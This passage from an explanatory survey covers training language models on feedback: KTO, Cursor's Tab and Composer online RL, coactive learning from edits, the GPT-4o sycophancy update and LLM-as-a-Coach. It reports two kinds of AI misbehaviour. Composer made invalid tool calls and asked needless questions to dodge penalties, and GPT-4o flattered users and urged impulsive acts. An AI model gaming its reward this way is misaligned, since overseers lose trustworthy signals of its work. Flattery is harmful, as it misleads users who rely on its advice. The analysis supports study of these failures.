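where z is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model in training has drifted from the starting model on average. Leaving out optional weights, KTO minimises 1 − σ(βs) for a good response and 1 − σ(−βs) for a bad one. Training therefore raises s for good responses and lowers it for bad ones.

A label has the most effect when s is close to zero. With β at 0.1, its effect when s is 50 is only about 3% as large. This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but a justified thumbs-down also does little to a response that training has already made much more likely. COACH's policy-gradient update has the same difficulty changing established behavior.

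KTO did well in Kim and colleagues' comparison, but a model or a program supplied the labels, not users. A user's label depends partly on what they expected, so someone used to a stronger model may reject a response that another person would welcome. KTO's reference point doesn't correct for this because it measures how far the model has drifted, not the user's standards.

### Accepted suggestions

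Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Suppose Cursor wants the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

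0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15. With a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The update multiplies the reward by ∇ log π(a | s), as COACH does with the trainer's score. Jain derives the update from the policy gradient theorem and mentions neither COACH nor TAMER, so the similarity doesn't show that COACH influenced it. Cursor rejected an alternative closer to TAMER, in which a separate model predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion and the program hides suggestions with a low predicted chance of acceptance. GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, apparently used such a filter in 2022, hiding suggestions whose predicted chance was below 15%.

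A policy gradient must be calculated from the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases each new version to users before calculating the next update. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

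A missing key press is hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, though the user may still have been reading it. TAMER avoids this problem by ignoring silence. GitHub uses language models to filter out ambiguous examples before training Copilot to suggest edits.

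### Coactive learning from edits

An edit is more than evaluative feedback because it also shows what the user wanted instead. A developer could train the model to imitate the edited text, but a busy customer-service worker may correct one wrong sentence and leave three clumsy ones. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, assume only that the revision is usually better than the draft. Their algorithm, CoRLL, works as follows:

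1. The model drafts a response. It can write several and choose the one with the highest reward implied by its own probabilities, as in DPO.
2. The user edits the draft.
3. The program stores the two versions as a comparison, with the revision as the preferred one.
4. DPO updates the model on a batch of these comparisons, typically 64.

When a user edits a model's draft, the edit implies that the user prefers the new version to the original. Because the same person is comparing two answers to the same prompt, any tendency to score high or low cancels out, as it does in an ordinary comparison. The user can also introduce wording that the model would rarely produce, which a labeller choosing between two of the model's drafts cannot do.

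Tucker and colleagues measure how informative an edit is by α, the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. If the draft is worth 4, the best possible text 9 and the revision 5, α is (5 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 0.2. For a model that always gives the response it scores highest, they prove that the average shortfall from the best possible response is at most

(average error in the edits + average loss of the preference learner) / α

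Small edits are therefore enough to learn from. However, with the same errors and losses, the guarantee is five times weaker at an α of 0.2 than when users make every text perfect.

No people edited text in the experiments, because it would have cost too much. A language model already trained for each task played the user. In one test, it rewrote only the last five tokens of each summary, and the model in training still improved. In another, it supplied a complete response that was better than the draft but not the best it could write. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the original ones:

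| Task | Improved responses | Improved responses, with errors | Comparisons of two drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |

The figures are the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model. In the column with errors, the simulated user sometimes made the text worse. The error rate rose during training, to over 35% for summaries and over 45% for the assistant, yet the results hardly changed. The advantage over comparing two drafts is harder to interpret because the improved responses came from a model that already did the task well, and some of its skill may have transferred to the trained model.

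Real edits can also mislead in consistent ways that this experiment didn't test. If a worker adds the refund amount to every letter, the model may learn to make up an amount. Privacy is another concern, because language models can memorise and reproduce private text. Tucker and colleagues leave open whether DPO has the same problem. They want users to understand that a company may use their edits to personalise the model.

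### Retraining every five hours

Users of a coding agent often reply with a complaint when its work goes wrong. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on such reactions. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automatic tests and releases the new version if they show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

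In a trial of Composer 1.5 with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and the company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Shorter waits may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

| System | Source of feedback | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| COACH on the TurtleBot | One researcher | 33 milliseconds |
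| Cursor Tab | Users | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer | Users | About 5 hours |
| Llama 2-Chat | Paid labellers | About a week |

Cursor's systems lie between live and batched feedback. They learn from the current model's behaviour, or something very close to it, but unlike the TurtleBot's trainer, users don't see their feedback take effect right away. User feedback is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

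Training also exposed mistakes in how Cursor calculated rewards. Composer calls tools to do things such as read files, and Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Clarifying questions were a harder case. The reward depended partly on the quality of Composer's edits, so the agent could avoid any penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but this incentive had no limit, and the agent would have edited less and less. The company noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

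Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in a live product, because every part of the system is a possible target, but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This protection fails when the trick is something users like.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

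By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to memory and to how recent the data was. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift.

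OpenAI thus said that ratings were probably one of the causes. Neither account reports a test in which the company retrained the model without them, so how much they contributed is unknown.

An invented example shows how an extra reward can change the outcome:

| Response | Main reward | User ratings | Total with ratings at 20% | Total with ratings at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
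| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The rewards for each response stay the same, but increasing the weight of user ratings makes flattery the better choice.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and its other automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight. User trials like this one measure thumbs ratings, choices between responses and how much people use the product. A model trained partly on ratings is likely to do well on these measures even if its advice has become worse.

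The episode also shows why TAMER's assumption that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences is risky for a chatbot. Someone who has just read enthusiastic advice to quit their job may approve of the advice before they can know how quitting will turn out.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model first. In its earlier post, it had said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Automatic tests fit into Cursor's five-hour cycle, but hands-on testing and measuring long-term satisfaction take longer, so protecting against flattery makes feedback slower.

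### Silent users and users who disagree

Most of Cobot's users gave it little feedback. OpenAI's two accounts don't include the share of ChatGPT's responses that users rate. If that share is small, the ratings may misrepresent how satisfied users are. For example, if 90% of users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, only about 64% of the ratings will be positive. Signals such as accepted suggestions reduce this problem because they require no extra effort from users, though heavy users still count for more.

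Collecting more ratings would not resolve disagreements among users. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, a shared model that learns from the majority will disappoint the rest. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It planned to offer several personalities and to let users influence a conversation by giving feedback during it.

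Edits suit personalisation because they show what one person prefers, and Tucker and colleagues propose using them for this purpose. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Both ideas partly return to TAMER's arrangement, in which one trainer shapes one agent. But personalisation can also give a model more information with which to flatter the user. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

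### Replacing the trainer with a model

Language models can judge far more responses than people can. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) made three passes through 7,500 prompts from real users, generating eight responses to each prompt every time. At 30 seconds per response, judging all 180,000 would take people 1,500 hours of work, or about 17 hours for each of the roughly 88 batches. A model can judge them during training, so every response from the current policy can receive feedback, as with COACH.

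The disadvantage of a model judge is that its errors are consistent. Different labellers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but a single model may make the same mistake thousands of times, and training will favour responses that benefit from it. If an assertive tone misleads the judge, for example, the policy could become more assertive without becoming more accurate. The error persists until somebody notices it, as it does with a frozen reward model.

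Model judges' ratings can also differ from people's. Cursor prefers real users partly because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

### LLM-as-a-Coach

A model judge usually writes an analysis before giving a score, but ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the score. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a chapter for a guidebook to Morocco calls both the food and the culture "amazing". A low score doesn't tell the policy that repetition was the problem. Their method, Experiential Learning, trains on written advice instead:

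1. The policy writes a response.
2. The coach, a language model, assesses it against a list of criteria called a rubric. It then writes general advice for similar tasks, such as using varied and specific descriptions.
3. A teacher model receives the original prompt together with the advice. The teacher is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training.
4. The policy, which sees the prompt but not the advice, trains to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of its own response.

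The quantity to minimise at each token is

Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / π_T(a))

where π is the policy, π_T is the teacher with the advice, and the sum covers the possible next tokens. Suppose the policy gives "amazing" a probability of 60% and "fragrant" 40%, while the advice leads the teacher to give them 20% and 80%. The sum is then 0.38, and it falls to 0 as the policy's probabilities approach the teacher's. After training, the policy no longer needs the advice.

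This gives feedback on every token, although the coach commented only on the response as a whole. Ye and colleagues note that their formula can be rewritten in terms of token-level advantages. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's is −1.1 for "amazing" and 0.7 for "fragrant", so training discourages the first word and encourages the second.

The baseline used the same rubrics and feedback models, but the judge gave a score from 1 to 10 and GRPO trained the policy on it. The researchers tested two policies, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The feedback came either from a frozen copy of the policy or from GPT-4o. In each cell below, the result for scores comes first and the result for coaching second:

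| Policy and source of feedback | New prompts of the same kind | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | Arena-Hard 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from itself | 79.2 / 80.0 | 37.3 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 21.8 | 30.5 / 31.0 | 74.3 / 76.0 |
| Qwen, from GPT-4o | 80.4 / 80.7 | 38.2 / 37.4 | 19.2 / 22.0 | 31.2 / 31.9 | 74.4 / 75.3 |
| OLMo, from itself | 76.0 / 77.1 | 45.9 / 50.8 | 42.1 / 47.5 | 23.3 / 26.2 | 78.8 / 78.8 |
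| OLMo, from GPT-4o | 76.8 / 78.2 | 44.7 / 48.5 | 40.3 / 46.2 | 22.5 / 25.1 | 77.8 / 78.0 |

Coaching did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons, with one loss and one tie. Many of the differences are small, and the evaluation depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the training rubrics, marked every test in the table, and supplied the feedback in half of the experiments. Ye and colleagues report the same trends with a stronger evaluator, but they give no figures for it and no human ratings.

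Other results suggest that coaching is harder to exploit. When Qwen supplied its own feedback, training on scores produced a larger gain than coaching on prompts the policy had already seen, but a smaller gain on new ones. This would happen if the policy had partly learned what earned high scores on the training prompts instead of how to write better responses.

A test with smaller models raises doubts about how much the coach's comments contribute. Scores on new prompts rose from 64.8 before training to 67.7 with reinforcement learning and 68.6 with coaching. They reached 68.1 when the teacher saw only the rubric, with no comments on the policy's response, so most of the gain didn't require a coach. The comments made more difference on IFEval, a separate test of following instructions. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 65.6% with the rubric alone, but was 68.8% with coaching.

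LLM-as-a-Coach does not descend from COACH, despite the similar name. Ye and colleagues cite neither COACH nor TAMER, and they use "coach" in its everyday sense, to contrast advice with judgement. COACH receives a number from a person, while LLM-as-a-Coach receives text from a model. The researchers acknowledge that a biased feedback model can still misdirect training, and their method doesn't address this.

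The same training can replace a coach's advice with other information, such as a worked solution or feedback from the environment. Ye and colleagues list *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* and *OpenClaw-RL*, both from 2026, among projects that adapt it to online learning. For instance, if a user replies that an answer was too technical, a teacher given that reply would favour simpler words, and the policy could learn to use them from the start.

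### Teaching robots in words

People had already used language models to give robots live feedback in words. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 35 people without technical expertise taught robots through a chat window. Google's language model PaLM 2 turned each message into code that defined a reward, and a planning program immediately moved a simulated robot to maximise it. The user watched and typed a correction if necessary, up to seven times per session.

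During a session, the corrections stayed in the language model's input and guided the code it wrote next, without changing its weights. This is known as in-context learning. It works quickly, but the model loses any instruction that no longer fits in the input. The researchers therefore updated the weights afterwards, training the model on a batch of 299 successful sessions so that it would respond better to future corrections.

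The main method trained the model to predict the rest of a session, including what the user would type. To respond to a new message, the model generated eight possible continuations and took the next step from the one that reached success in the fewest rounds. On 27 tasks not in the training data, the success rate rose from 39.4% to 66.3%. Successful sessions averaged 1.9 rounds, down from 2.4. A simpler version that learned to predict only the final code succeeded more often on the first attempt, but gained less from corrections and reached 59.4% overall.

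The teachers' skill also mattered. The researchers labelled the sessions of the most successful users during training, then had the model respond to everyone as if they belonged to that group. Without this step, success on new tasks was 10.5 percentage points lower in tests on two of the five types of robot. On real robots, with only four or five attempts at each of eight tasks, the model's average success rate rose from 53.8% before training to 75% after.

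Ye and colleagues later used a similar sequence for text, although they don't cite the robot project. Advice first influences a model through its input, and training then builds the effect into the weights. People wrote the robot's corrections after watching what it did, whereas in LLM-as-a-Coach another language model writes the advice.
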